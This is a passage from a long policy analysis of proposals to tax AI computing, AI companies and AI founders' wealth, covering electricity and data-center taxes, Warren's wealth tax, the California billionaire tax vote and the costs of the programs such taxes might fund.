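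His main argument comes from a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally consume and not the things businesses use to produce it. If a tax makes computing more expensive, a drug company may run fewer simulations and do more laboratory work even when simulations are the better method, which leaves the country with less to share. A tax on the finished medicine raises money without affecting how the company makes it.

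One of the conditions is that the government can tax pure profits well. American law does this badly when AI founders' gains are in unsold shares. So the result is a good reason to prefer taxes on profits and gains where Congress can enact them, but it doesn't prove that a tax on computing is worse than no tax.

Albrecht adds that data centers are capital, and that economists have long argued against taxing capital because workers eventually bear the loss through lower wages. This is less settled than he implies. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best tax rate on capital is well above zero, partly because they assume that investors respond less strongly to taxes.

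He also thinks AI computing may benefit people who don't pay for it, in which case the ideal tax would be a subsidy. But he is wary of basing policy on that, since anyone can assert a benefit or harm that suits their side. His more practical point is that a narrow definition of computing would encourage companies to relabel what they do, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. An electricity tax avoids some of this problem because a meter measures electricity use regardless of what the computers are doing.

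Albrecht notes that the economic harm from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a tax of five cents per kilowatt-hour would do 25 times as much damage as a one-cent tax while raising at most five times as much money. This is a strong argument against funding a national health program with an AI tax. It also means that a one-cent tax would do very little harm, which makes his title hard to defend for a tax that low.

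In *Future tax policy*, Korinek (2026) takes a middle position, based on work with Lee Lockwood. He would distinguish AI services sold to final consumers from AI that businesses use as productive capital. A tax on consumer services would cover a person's $20 chatbot subscription but not a law firm's. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, though the company had no say over the article.

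Albrecht regards a tax with that exemption as an ordinary sales tax and doesn't seem to mind it. It would be close to useless for Warren or Casar, because it would exempt a law firm that replaced its paralegals with AI but tax a paralegal who used a chatbot to look for another job. No redesign can resolve this conflict, because AI displaces workers as a business input, and the standard theory says not to tax business inputs.

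If the worry is that the tax code favors machines, Albrecht would fix that before creating a new tax. A payroll tax cut would correct the imbalance without raising the price of computing.

### Taxing windfalls or taking shares

Ramzanali sorts his 34 options by who would pay. Besides data-center taxes, they include ten aimed at AI companies and their products, four at employers who automate, and five general reforms such as a wealth tax. He wants lawmakers to consider more than revenue, since a tax can also discourage speculative investment or limit a company's power. Two of his options for AI companies are better suited to sharing a windfall than any of the taxes above.

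A windfall profits tax applies only to profits above a normal return. If a company invests $10 billion and investors would have been satisfied with a 10% return, the first $1 billion of yearly profit is exempt. If the company makes $3 billion, a 50% tax on the other $2 billion would raise $1 billion. Gordon and Patel accept that taxing a true windfall wouldn't discourage the investment behind it, but they warn that such profits are hard to capture and that serious revenue may be years away. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable in October 2026, according to Ramzanali. Congress would also have to decide what return is normal for a risky investment. Someone who backs ten AI companies may need a huge return from one to make up for losing everything on the other nine.

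Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take stock from the largest AI companies instead of taxing their profits. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, that leaves the Treasury with half of each company's equity. A company with one billion shares that paid by issuing new ones would have to issue another billion, which would reduce a founder's 10% stake to 5%. A company that also runs other businesses would separate them first, and only the AI part would owe shares. The government would put the stock in a fund that could make annual payments to Americans, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

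Taking a half stake in AI companies works even if they have no profits, and it adds nothing to the cost of using AI. But the public would lose money if the companies' value crashed. The bigger worry is that investors would expect Congress to do it again, whatever the bill promised, and would demand higher returns before funding the next company. The government would also be regulating companies it half owned, so it would lose money whenever a safety rule lowered their value. Sam Altman has told Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies, but that doesn't mean he would accept a stake as large as half.

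### How the options compare

| Option | What it taxes | Who pays | Ease of avoidance | As AI grows | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (Warren) | Kilowatt-hours | Data centers, mostly through power bills | Hard, if it covers on-site power | Revenue rises, but more slowly than computing | Makes a business input dearer; minor at one cent |
| Data-center receipts (Wyden) | Revenue or a deemed minimum | Data-center operators | Moderate; depends on the markup and on foreign sites | Rises with spending on computing | Makes a business input dearer; harsh on thin margins |
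| Tokens or AI revenue (Casar) | The higher of two calculations | Large AI companies and some users of open-weight models | Fairly easy with open-weight models | Rises with AI sales, faster if unemployment rises | Makes a business input dearer; may shrink free services |
| Computing power | Chips or processing time | Chip owners or renters | Fairly easy to relabel or move | Depends on how the law measures better chips | Discourages computing most directly |
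| Consumer AI services (Korinek) | Sales to individuals | Consumers, through sellers | Moderate; people could buy through a business | Rises with personal use only | Small |
| Windfall profits | Profit above a normal return | Very profitable companies | Fairly easy to shift profits or inflate costs | Little at first, possibly a lot later | Small, if Congress sets the normal return correctly |
| Public ownership (Sanders) | Half of a company's shares | Existing shareholders | Hard for today's companies, easier for new ones | Rises with share values | No cost per use, but could deter investors |

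Warren's electricity tax is the best choice for a Congress that wants a modest sum soon and doesn't trust companies' accounts. Wyden's is better if the money raised has to grow with AI and Congress can write a sound deemed minimum. Casar's 3% on revenue would be simpler than either if he dropped the token calculation, though it would then leave free and internal use untaxed. Imposing all three would tax the same computing several times, since the data center's electricity and receipts are both part of the cost of a token.

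### Where the plans stand after the November elections

Supporters of an AI tax quote Josh Hawley more hopefully than any other Republican, but he hasn't endorsed one. After calling the effort "not bad" in June, he told Roll Call that the first step was guardrails. He wanted to give working people a say in how companies adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns, and to protect them from higher electricity rates. He mentioned "other ways" to make AI companies serve the public only after that. A tax that lowers household bills would probably have a better chance of winning his vote than one that pays for Warren's health plan.

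None of the main plans had become law by the time of the elections:

- Warren's electricity tax was still a proposal in an op-ed, and Representative Andrea Salinas's one-cent bill had gone to three House committees.

- Wyden's data-center tax was a discussion draft.

- Casar's bill had gone to two House committees, Education and Workforce and Ways and Means, according to the U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA lists three co-sponsors, all Democrats, and no votes.

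- Sanders introduced his ownership bill in June. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added another, which would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Any of these still pending will lapse when this Congress ends in January. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches in August, so the party would first have to agree on one. Senate rules let some tax bills pass with a simple majority, but President Trump can veto them until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A law therefore seems unlikely in the next two years, and that time would be better used to settle definitions and get revenue estimates.

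Voters seem more willing than Congress to tax AI. Ramzanali cites an October poll for Project 270 in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But such a general question is easy to agree with, and the result doesn't show that voters would accept higher prices for AI or prefer one tax to another.

Congress has been much more willing to make data centers pay for the grid. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 (Hale 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Senate Democrats blocked it as too weak, but on November 19 the Senate passed a stronger measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 to 33. Hawley and Mike Rounds were the only Republicans to vote no in the Senate, which is another reason not to count on Hawley for a tax. The act would direct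 federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House still had to agree to it.

Senator Martin Heinrich's office estimates that the bill would make data centers pay about $35 billion more toward transmission over ten years than they would under current policy. That is about $3.5 billion a year, slightly more than a one-cent electricity tax would raise in 2026, though the money would go toward the grid instead of the Treasury. Companies that had just taken on this cost would have a stronger case against a new tax on the same electricity. But the bill would also make utilities report the power they sell to data centers separately. This would give the Treasury much of the data it needs to collect Warren's tax, but not data on the electricity that data centers generate themselves.

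## Working out a wealth tax on AI fortunes

Warren's wealth tax would reach AI fortunes that the income tax mostly misses. Under the bill she introduced in March 2026, a founder with $10 billion in shares would owe $289 million a year, even if they sold none of them. But the Supreme Court might well strike the tax down, and the revenue estimate depends on a guess about how much tax people would avoid, which could be badly wrong in either direction.

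### How a founder can get rich without owing much income tax

Suppose a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $10 billion. The founder owes no tax on the gain until they sell. At the top federal capital gains rate of 23.8%, they would need to sell $131 million of shares and pay $31 million in tax to have $100 million to spend.

Borrowing avoids the tax because a loan isn't income. At 5% interest, a $100 million loan backed by the shares costs $5 million a year, and the founder keeps shares that may be rising much faster than 5%. Senator Warren said in a speech that billionaires pay for yachts and trips to space this way (Senator Warren's office, 2024). Founders of private companies can't do it as easily because banks are more cautious about lending against shares that aren't publicly traded.

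If the founder dies without selling, the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at the price on the day of death. They can then sell the shares, repay the loan and owe no income tax on decades of growth. The estate tax takes 40% of what a person leaves above $15 million, but it exempts money left to a spouse or charity, and trusts can shelter much of the rest. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns. Those who died paid 0.8% of their wealth in estate tax if they were married and 7% if they were single.

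### Whether billionaires pay lower rates than a Boston teacher

Warren writes that some of the wealthiest Americans pay lower tax rates than a Boston public school teacher. A single teacher who earns $100,000 would owe roughly $13,200 in federal income tax, $4,700 in state income tax and $1,450 in Medicare tax, or about 19% of salary. Pension contributions would lower that rate a little, and sales and property taxes would add a few points. Boston teachers are an odd choice for the comparison because public school teachers in Massachusetts generally don't pay Social Security tax, which would add another $6,200 for most workers on the same salary.

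A billionaire's tax rate depends on what counts as income and who is counted as paying the corporate tax. For example, a founder might earn a $10 million salary and pay $4 million in tax on it. The founder's share of the company's profit is $200 million, on which the company pays $30 million in tax, and the founder's stake rises in value by $1 billion.

| What counts as income | What counts as the founder's tax | Rate |
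|---|---|---|
| Salary | Income tax | 40% |
| Salary and share of profit | Income tax | 1.9% |
| Salary and share of profit | Income tax and share of corporate tax | 16.2% |
| Salary and rise in the stake's value | Income tax and share of corporate tax | 3.4% |

Balkir and colleagues use roughly the third method. They put the rate for the top 400 at 24% in 2018–2020, down from 30% in 2010–2017. The whole population paid 30%, and people with the highest earnings from work paid 45%.

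The economist David Splinter reached the opposite result from the same starting point, according to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025). He adjusted for Forbes fortunes that families split across several tax returns, removed capital income he thought the study counted twice, and added taxes he thought it had missed. By his estimate, the top 400 pay a rate 13 percentage points above the overall rate. The Cato Institute also considers the lower estimates flawed, but acknowledges that results in this field depend heavily on researchers' assumptions.

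Even the 24% estimate is higher than the teacher's 19%, although sales and property taxes would close some of the gap. Since 24% is an average, some of the 400 presumably pay much less. Warren's claim about "some" of the wealthiest is therefore easy to defend, but it would be wrong to say billionaires in general pay lower rates than teachers.

Her case is stronger for AI founders than this research suggests. The third method counts company profits, and several leading AI developers make none. A founder of such a company would appear to pay 40% even after becoming $1 billion richer. Only a measure that includes unrealized gains would show how little tax that founder paid.

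*Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill (Warren, Jayapal and Boyle, 2026), also reports that the bottom 99% of families owed 7.2% of their wealth in taxes in 2019, while the top 0.1% owed 3.2%. These percentages compare taxes with wealth rather than income, so they aren't tax rates in the usual sense. A nurse with $20,000 in savings who pays $15,000 in tax would be at 75%, mostly because the nurse owns so little.

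### What Warren's bill would charge

Warren introduced the bill, S. 4246, two months before her op-ed. The U.S. Senate's *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (2026) has ten cosponsors and is before the Finance Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington introduced a House version, which has 39, according to PRIA's *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026*. The yearly rates would be:

- nothing on a household's first $50 million of net worth
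- 2% on net worth between $50 million and $1 billion
- 3% on anything above $1 billion, rising to 6% if Congress creates a universal health program that bans duplicate private insurance

In a letter to Warren, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2026) estimated that about 260,000 households would pay $514 billion in the first year and $6.17 trillion over ten years, or $7.95 trillion at the 6% rate. They assumed that payments would start in 2026, but according to PRIA, the bill applies to years that begin after December 31, 2026, so the first valuation date would be the last day of 2027 at the earliest.

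The bill would give the Internal Revenue Service an extra $100 billion over about a decade and require it to audit at least 30% of the people who owe the tax. With 260,000 households owing the tax, that would mean at least 78,000 audits a year, many of them involving private companies, real estate and art.

### A founder with $10 billion in private shares

A founder who owns 10% of a private AI company worth $100 billion, and has no other assets or debts, would owe 2% of $950 million and 3% of $9 billion. That comes to $19 million plus $270 million, or $289 million a year. At the 6% rate the bill would be $559 million.

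The hard part is establishing that the stake is worth $10 billion. The U.S. Senate's *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier version with much the same provisions, gives the Treasury a year to write valuation rules. Tax Notes points out that it allows formulas but doesn't require them. The Treasury would have several options:

- The latest funding round. If investors have just paid a price that values the company at $100 billion, a 10% stake is worth $10 billion on paper. But investors usually buy preferred shares, which pay out first if the company fails, so the founder's ordinary shares are worth less.

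- An appraisal. Appraisers often apply a discount to shares that are hard to sell. A 30% discount would value the stake at $7 billion and cut the tax to $199 million. The bill sets special penalties for claiming 65% or less of the correct value, so a founder who claimed 70% would escape them. The Treasury could limit such discounts, and it should.

- The eventual sale price. Suppose the founder sells for $16.1 billion after five years, and the formula assumes that the shares grew by 10% a year. The Treasury would work backward to a value of $10 billion at the start and charge $289 million for that year, plus interest. This relies on a real price, but the money could arrive many years late.

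A founder who sells shares to pay the wealth tax also owes capital gains tax on the sale, and can't deduct one tax from the other. Raising $289 million would therefore mean selling about $379 million of stock, or 3.8% of the stake. If the company's value never changed, the founder would have sold about a third of the stake after ten years. If it grew by around 4% a year, the remaining shares would be worth about as much as the original stake.

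A private company can arrange for its employees and founders to sell shares to investors, and large AI companies have done this. A founder could also borrow to pay the tax. The bill would let the Treasury postpone payment for up to five years for people with severe cash constraints.

If the company's valuation halves the following year, the next bill drops to $139 million, but the founder still owes $289 million for the year before, which is now 5.8% of what they own. The 2024 text includes no refund. In a crash, investors might not buy the shares at any reasonable price, and a founder who had postponed several payments could owe them all when the stake was worth least. Congress could reduce this risk by taxing the average value over three years.

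The law professors Galle, Gamage and Shanske (2023) propose a more complete fix, in which the government takes a notional share of a hard-to-value asset instead of cash. The Treasury would record a claim on 2.89% of the founder's shares and collect when the founder sold. If the stake halved in value, the claim would fall from $289 million to about $145 million, so the government would share the founder's losses. Nobody would need an exact valuation each year. But Congress couldn't spend the money until founders sold, which makes this method a poor way to fund health and education programs that have to pay their bills every month.

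### Higher capital gains rates or a yearly tax on gains

Congress could also reach some of this wealth through the income tax. Senator Markey's office (2026) says his Equal Tax Act would tax all forms of income at the same rates for people who make more than $1 million. If that raised the top capital gains rate to the 40.8% that applies to wages, a founder who sold $100 million of shares would pay $40.8 million instead of $23.8 million. But founders would have even more reason not to sell. To prevent that, Congress would also need to tax gains at death.

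Another option is to treat large loans as sales, so that a founder who borrowed $100 million against shares would owe capital gains tax on that amount. U.S. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has shown interest in the problem with the *Redistribution Of Billions by Instituting New High-income Obligations on Overlooked Debt Act* (2026).

A yearly tax on gains goes further, because it would apply to the rise in a stake's value whether or not the owner sold. The table compares the options for a founder whose shares go from almost nothing to $10 billion in one year, then fall to $5 billion the next. The founder sells only enough shares to pay the tax, and the figures exclude any tax on those sales.

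| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | $0 | $0 |
| Capital gains rate of 40.8%, on sale | $0 | $0 |
| Yearly tax on gains, at 23.8% | $2.38 billion | Refund or credit of $1.19 billion |
| Warren's wealth tax | $289 million | $139 million |

A tax on gains would take much more from a new fortune at first, but unlike the wealth tax, it would collect nothing in years when the shares didn't rise. The wealth tax is relatively light on the fast-growing fortunes Warren worries about most. If an investment returns 20% a year, a 2.89% wealth tax takes about 14% of the return, but if it returns 5%, the tax takes 58%. An heir with a slow-growing portfolio would therefore give up a larger share of their gains than the founder of a booming AI company.

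A tax on gains suits AI windfalls better than a wealth tax does, as long as Congress is willing to pay refunds after a crash. In *Is Taxing Wealth Possible?*, Monroe (2026) supports taxing both wealth and the unrealized gains of the rich, and argues that this could help with debt, inequality and slow growth at once.

### Whether the Supreme Court would allow it

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. For a wealth tax, this would produce absurd differences in rates. Two states with equal populations would each owe the same total, perhaps $3 billion. If rich residents owned $600 billion in one state and $100 billion in the other, the rate would be 0.5% in the first and 3% in the second. The Sixteenth Amendment lifts this requirement for taxes on "incomes", but a wealth tax isn't a tax on income.

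In *Moore v. United States* (2024), a couple challenged a tax of about $15,000 on their share of profits that a company in India had earned but never paid out. The Supreme Court upheld the tax 7–2. The majority reasoned that the company had realized the income and that Congress could attribute it to shareholders. It also said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax wealth or the rise in an asset's value.

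The separate opinions were more discouraging for Warren. Four justices took the view that a gain must be realized before Congress can tax it as income. This directly threatens a yearly tax on gains, since one more vote would make a majority.

For the wealth tax, the legal question is instead whether it counts as a "direct" tax. Supporters argue that the framers meant little more than land taxes and fixed taxes per person. But in 1895 the Court extended the term to taxes on personal property, and Warren's bill would tax land as well. *Warren, Jayapal, Boyle Introduce Ultra-Millionaire Tax on Fortunes Over $50 Million* (2021), from Senator Warren's office, linked to letters defending the tax's constitutionality. Those letters predate *Moore*, and a legislator shouldn't rely on them alone.

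If the Court struck the tax down after two years, the Treasury might have to refund about $1 trillion, with interest. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a fallback into the bill. The safest fallback would be a higher capital gains tax, charged when an asset is sold, with interest added for the years the owner waited to sell. It would reach much of the same wealth and satisfy even the justices who insist on a sale before a gain is taxed.

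### Whether people would leave or hide their wealth

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a founder couldn't escape a federal wealth tax by moving to Monaco. They would have to give up their citizenship, and Warren's summary describes a 40% tax on net worth above $50 million for anyone who does. The founder with $10 billion would owe $3.98 billion, nearly 14 times the ordinary annual tax.

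The 2024 text doesn't seem to do this. It applies the 40% rate to the two lower brackets and leaves out the bracket above $1 billion. Under a literal reading, the founder would owe 40% of the first $1 billion and 3% of the rest, or $670 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it's worth checking whether the 2026 bill corrects it. The exit tax also can't stop future founders from starting their companies elsewhere.

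Hidden and undervalued wealth is probably the bigger problem. Saez and Zucman assume that people will reduce what they owe by 15%. They based this on four studies of how much reported wealth falls in response to a 1% wealth tax. The drop was about 0.5% in Sweden and in Denmark, 2.5% in Colombia and 28.5% in Switzerland. They averaged the four figures and doubled the result for a 2% tax, which gave 16%.

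The studies behind this average disagree widely. The first three alone would imply that people avoid about 2% of Warren's tax, while the Swiss study would imply 57%. Saez and Zucman consider the Swiss result an outlier because it extrapolates from very small differences in tax rates, and because Switzerland doesn't require banks and other third parties to report what people own. Those are good reasons to give it less weight, but private AI shares are also hard for a third party to value, so the Scandinavian figures may understate how much tax their owners would avoid.

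If the $6.17 trillion estimate already allows for 15% avoidance, the Swiss response would cut it to about $3.1 trillion and the response in the other three countries would raise it to about $7.1 trillion. But the estimate may not include that allowance. The first-year figure equals exactly 2% of the $22.6 trillion above the $50 million threshold, plus the billionaire surcharge, and Saez and Zucman don't show where they subtract the 15%. If they left it out, subtracting it would lower first-year revenue from $514 billion to $437 billion.

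Edwards (2026) argues in *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, a Cato Institute paper, that wealth taxes raise little revenue while driving capital away and slowing growth. Common Dreams reports an estimate that a rival tax on billionaires would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. The Tax Foundation puts the figure at about $3.3 trillion because of tax avoidance.

The estimate also depends on the stock market. In 2021 Warren's office expected a tax with the same $50 million threshold to reach 100,000 households and raise at least $3 trillion. Both figures have since more than doubled, largely because share prices rose. An AI crash would push some households below the threshold, so revenue could fall faster than wealth. For example, a household whose fortune fell from $100 million to $50 million would owe nothing instead of $1 million.

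### What happened in California

California came close to testing some of these predictions. Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide net worth of people with more than $1 billion who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. A healthcare workers' union proposed it, mainly to replace federal health funding that the state expected to lose.

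Supporters said the tax would raise about $100 billion, based on an estimate from an overlapping group of researchers that included Saez and Zucman. One version of the estimate started with $2.18 trillion of billionaire wealth, subtracted 10% for avoidance and applied the 5% rate to get $98 billion.

Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, expected only about $30 billion. Both work at Stanford's conservative-leaning Hoover Institution. They found that the supporters' starting figure included about $255 billion held by people who had left California before 2025, and that later departures had removed another 28.6% of the tax base. City Journal named Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, the investor Peter Thiel and the director Steven Spielberg among those who moved wealth out of the tax's reach before the January deadline.

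By a rough calculation, those two corrections would reduce the estimate to about $69 billion. Most of the remaining drop comes from judgments about how much of the tax would survive in court and which assets it would cover. In June, the Hoover Institution's *Why the Billionaire Wealth Tax Would Spell Disaster for California* (2026) still gave Rauh's estimate as $40 billion. The departures are solid evidence that a 10% allowance for avoidance was too low, but they don't reduce the total to $30 billion by themselves.

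Jaros and Rauh also argue that California would have lost money overall, because billionaires pay the state an estimated $3.3–5.8 billion a year in income tax and those who left would stop paying. After subtracting that lost revenue, they estimate the wealth tax's value to the state at minus $38.9 billion.

That result is less certain than the count of departures. It implies that the lost income tax is worth about $69 billion today. If the people who left had paid 28.6% of the midpoint of that range, the state would be losing $1.3 billion a year. Losing $69 billion at that rate would take 53 years, so the losses would have to grow quickly or many more people would have to leave. Jaros and Rauh tested a wide range of assumptions, and 15% of their results were positive.

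Some of the alarm came from the measure's language about weighting net worth by control of a company, which Jaros and Rauh say affected how people responded. A founder with 13% of a company's shares and 61% of its votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, could owe nearly five times as much if the state valued the stake by votes instead of shares. The 2024 text of Warren's bill has no such rule, and she would be wise not to add one. Zuckerberg said he would stay in California and arranged for Meta to help him pay without losing his ownership stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). That suggests very rich founders can solve the cash problem when they want to, at least at listed companies.

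Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. The $378 million in the headline is less than the $500 million that one person with $10 billion would have owed. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state teachers' association also opposed the measure, so spending alone doesn't explain the result.

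Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. Only another ballot measure can undo it, and the union has talked about trying again in 2028. Proposition 42 does not affect a federal tax.

California is a weak guide to how many people would leave to avoid Warren's tax, because moving to Florida is far easier than giving up US citizenship. It is more useful for judging the politics. On the same day, Californians made permanent an extra tax on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Newsom, who called a state wealth tax a bad deal for California, supports a national minimum tax instead.

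## Comparing the cost of the programs Warren wants with what the taxes could raise

Warren's taxes could plausibly pay for free education, a national jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance, but not for universal health care as well. The first three programs would together cost roughly $370–750 billion a year, and her taxes might raise $390–860 billion, most of it from the wealth tax. A public health plan for everyone would cost the federal government at least another $1.5 trillion a year, about 500 times what a one-cent electricity tax would raise in 2026.

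### Universal health care

Warren doesn't say in her op-ed what kind of universal health care she means. Her wealth tax bill suggests the largest kind, a single-payer system in which the government insures everyone, because the bill's higher top rate depends on a ban on private insurance that duplicates government coverage.

The federal government already subsidizes most Americans' health insurance through Medicare, Medicaid and tax breaks for employer coverage. These subsidies will cost $2.4 trillion in 2026, and 30 million people will still be uninsured, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance, 2026 to 2036*.

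The best official estimate of a single-payer system's cost is six years old. Swagel (2020), in *How CBO Analyzes Proposals for a Single-Payer Health Care System*, estimated that five possible designs would each add $1.5–3.0 trillion to federal health subsidies in 2030. Total public and private health spending would change much less, ranging from a $0.7 trillion decrease to a $0.3 trillion increase.

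The two measures differ because public insurance replaces private premiums. Suppose a family and an employer together pay $25,000 a year in premiums, and the family pays another $2,000 in medical bills. If a public plan covers the same care for $25,000, federal spending rises by $25,000 while the country's total health spending falls by $2,000. Whether the family gains depends on how much its taxes rise.

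*Understanding CBO's Medicare for All Cost Estimates*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, says that only the $3.0 trillion design includes the comprehensive long-term care found in recent Medicare for All bills. It also notes that CBO's estimates are lower than most partly because CBO expects that doctors and hospitals couldn't meet all the new demand. Some of the savings would therefore come from people not getting care they wanted.

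Two estimates from the summer of 2026 measure different kinds of spending. American Action Forum's *Medicare for All* puts the net cost to the federal government at $4.1 trillion in 2028. Researchers at Yale and the University of Maryland found that single payer would cut national spending by $1.04 trillion a year, according to Scientific American's *Scientists calculated how much money and lives ‘Medicare for All’ might save*. The system they studied would still cost $4.24 trillion a year. If the government paid all of that and already pays $2.4 trillion, it would need about $1.8 trillion more, which is within CBO's range.

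Each estimate favors its own side of the debate. Yale's savings depend heavily on paying hospitals at Medicare's rates, which for inpatient care are more than 40% below what private insurers pay. American Action Forum's $4.1 trillion, added to current subsidies, is over a fifth more than the country now spends on health in total. Rising costs could explain much of the difference by 2028, but the figure belongs at the top of the range.

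Lowering the Medicare age to 50 would be a smaller step and much cheaper. The Yale researchers estimate that it would cost about $180 billion a year, according to the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna's *Rep. Khanna’s Statement on New Yale Analysis* (2026). The higher rate in Warren's wealth tax bill would raise about $178 billion a year, but this step isn't universal, so it wouldn't trigger that rate.

### Free education and apprenticeships

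The cheapest version would be free community college. In 2021, the Biden administration's American Families Plan put the cost at $109 billion over ten years, or about $11 billion a year.

Warren proposed much more in her 2019 presidential campaign, when she estimated that free public college and the cancellation of most student debt would cost $1.25 trillion over ten years. Debt cancellation accounted for $640 billion, which leaves $61 billion a year, mainly for tuition and grants. Both estimates came from the plans' sponsors, and prices have risen considerably since.

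Apprenticeships would add less because employers pay the wages. If the government gave employers $5,000 a year toward training each of a million apprentices, it would spend $5 billion, bringing the total to $16–66 billion. The cost would depend heavily on the states, which run most public colleges. A state that subsidizes tuition generously might cut its own support once federal money arrived, unless Congress required it to keep paying.

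### A jobs guarantee

The jobs bill Warren has cosponsored is small. The U.S. Senate's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Cory Booker of New Jersey introduced in February, would set up a pilot program. The pilot would fund up to 15 local programs in areas of high unemployment, according to congress.wiki's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026). Under the U.S. House's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act* (2026), anyone in a local program's area who applied would get a job, and federal money would stop after three years.

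The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank that opposes a national jobs program, cites a leading earlier proposal for one that would cost $543 billion a year for 10.7 million jobs, or about $50,700 per job. At that rate, 15 pilots with 10,000 workers each would cost $7.6 billion a year.

In *After the Wreckage* (2026), Tcherneva, a Levy Institute economist and one of the idea's leading advocates, gives a range of $314–627 billion a year, or 0.8–1.5% of GDP. Those percentages imply an economy of about $40 trillion, so the estimate seems to be an average over future years. The same shares of 2026 GDP would be about $260–490 billion.

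The cost of a jobs guarantee is hard to predict because it depends on who applies. Economists used to describe the guarantee as a buffer that grows in recessions and shrinks in booms. Tcherneva now wants it to be permanent, with a base wage of about $20 an hour and full benefits, so that private employers have to match those terms. Her example is an Uber driver who leaves to run a meals program.

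By her figures, 24% of American workers, about 39 million people, earn less than $20 an hour. If one in ten of them switched to the program, it would have about 4 million more workers and cost about $200 billion more. Many employers would raise pay to keep their staff, as she wants, but nobody knows how many.

Tcherneva blames the problems with earlier programs abroad mainly on poor funding and temporary designs. If she is right, a three-year pilot could fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to a permanent program. The pilot would still help show how many people apply and whether local governments can find them worthwhile work.

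### Stronger unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is the easiest of the four to price. In February, CBO's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) projected $43.4 billion in regular benefits for 2026, with about 6 million people receiving an average of $471 a week for 15.5 weeks.

Before Wyden's October bill, Warren cosponsored a detailed reform, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). It has a similar 26-week minimum and federally paid extensions, which would start at 13 weeks when unemployment reached 5.5% and lengthen as the rate rose. It would also replace 75% of a worker's earlier pay, up to a state maximum.

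Extra weeks would also start if the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. That would catch a sudden slump early, but it could miss gradual job losses to AI. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year from 4.6%, it would take more than two years to reach 5.5%, the level at which extra benefits would begin nationwide.

A similar reform would have raised yearly spending by $36 billion, from $29.6 billion to $65.9 billion, at the unemployment rate of 2016–2019, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Costs of UI eligibility and standard benefit levels now and under reform*. The same percentage increase applied to CBO's 2026 figure would add $53 billion. State payroll taxes normally pay for regular benefits, so the federal share would depend on whether Congress sent the states money or required them to pay more.

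Spending on unemployment insurance in a good year understates what the program can cost in a bad one. Benefits reached $156 billion in 2010, five times the normal level, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance Financing* (2017).

### Costs and revenues side by side

The table shows billions of dollars a year. The estimates come from different years, so small differences between them mean little.

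| Program | Low cost | High cost | Tax | Low revenue | High revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | 1,500 | 4,100 | Wealth tax | 310 | 617 |
| Jobs guarantee | 314 | 627 | Higher corporate rate | 77 | 135 |
| Education and apprenticeships | 16 | 66 | Smaller write-offs for equipment | 2 | 36 |
| Unemployment insurance | 36 | 53 | Higher capital gains tax | 0 | 29 |
| | | | Stronger minimum tax | 0 | 14 |
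| | | | Data-center electricity | 3 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,866** | **4,846** | **Total** | **392** | **863** |

The wealth tax figures are one-tenth of the ten-year estimates, and the low figure is based on Swiss levels of avoidance. The electricity figures range from a one-cent tax in 2026 to a five-cent tax in 2030, assuming no cut in electricity use. For write-offs, the low figure is for Warner's data-center bill and the high figure is for ending bonus depreciation in every industry. Much of that money would come in the early years, with less later.

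The high figures for the other three taxes come from the Treasury's proposals for fiscal year 2025, which predate the 2025 tax law. The proposals would have raised the corporate rate to 28% and the minimum tax to 21%. They would also have taxed capital gains like wages for people with incomes above $1 million, and taxed large gains at death. The low corporate figure assumes a 25% rate. The two zeros reflect the risk that Congress raises only the rates, in which case companies could rely on write-offs and investors could hold their shares until they die.

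The totals are probably too high because the taxes overlap. For example, a higher corporate rate would reduce share prices, and therefore revenue from the wealth tax.

Some of the taxes could pay for a program alone:
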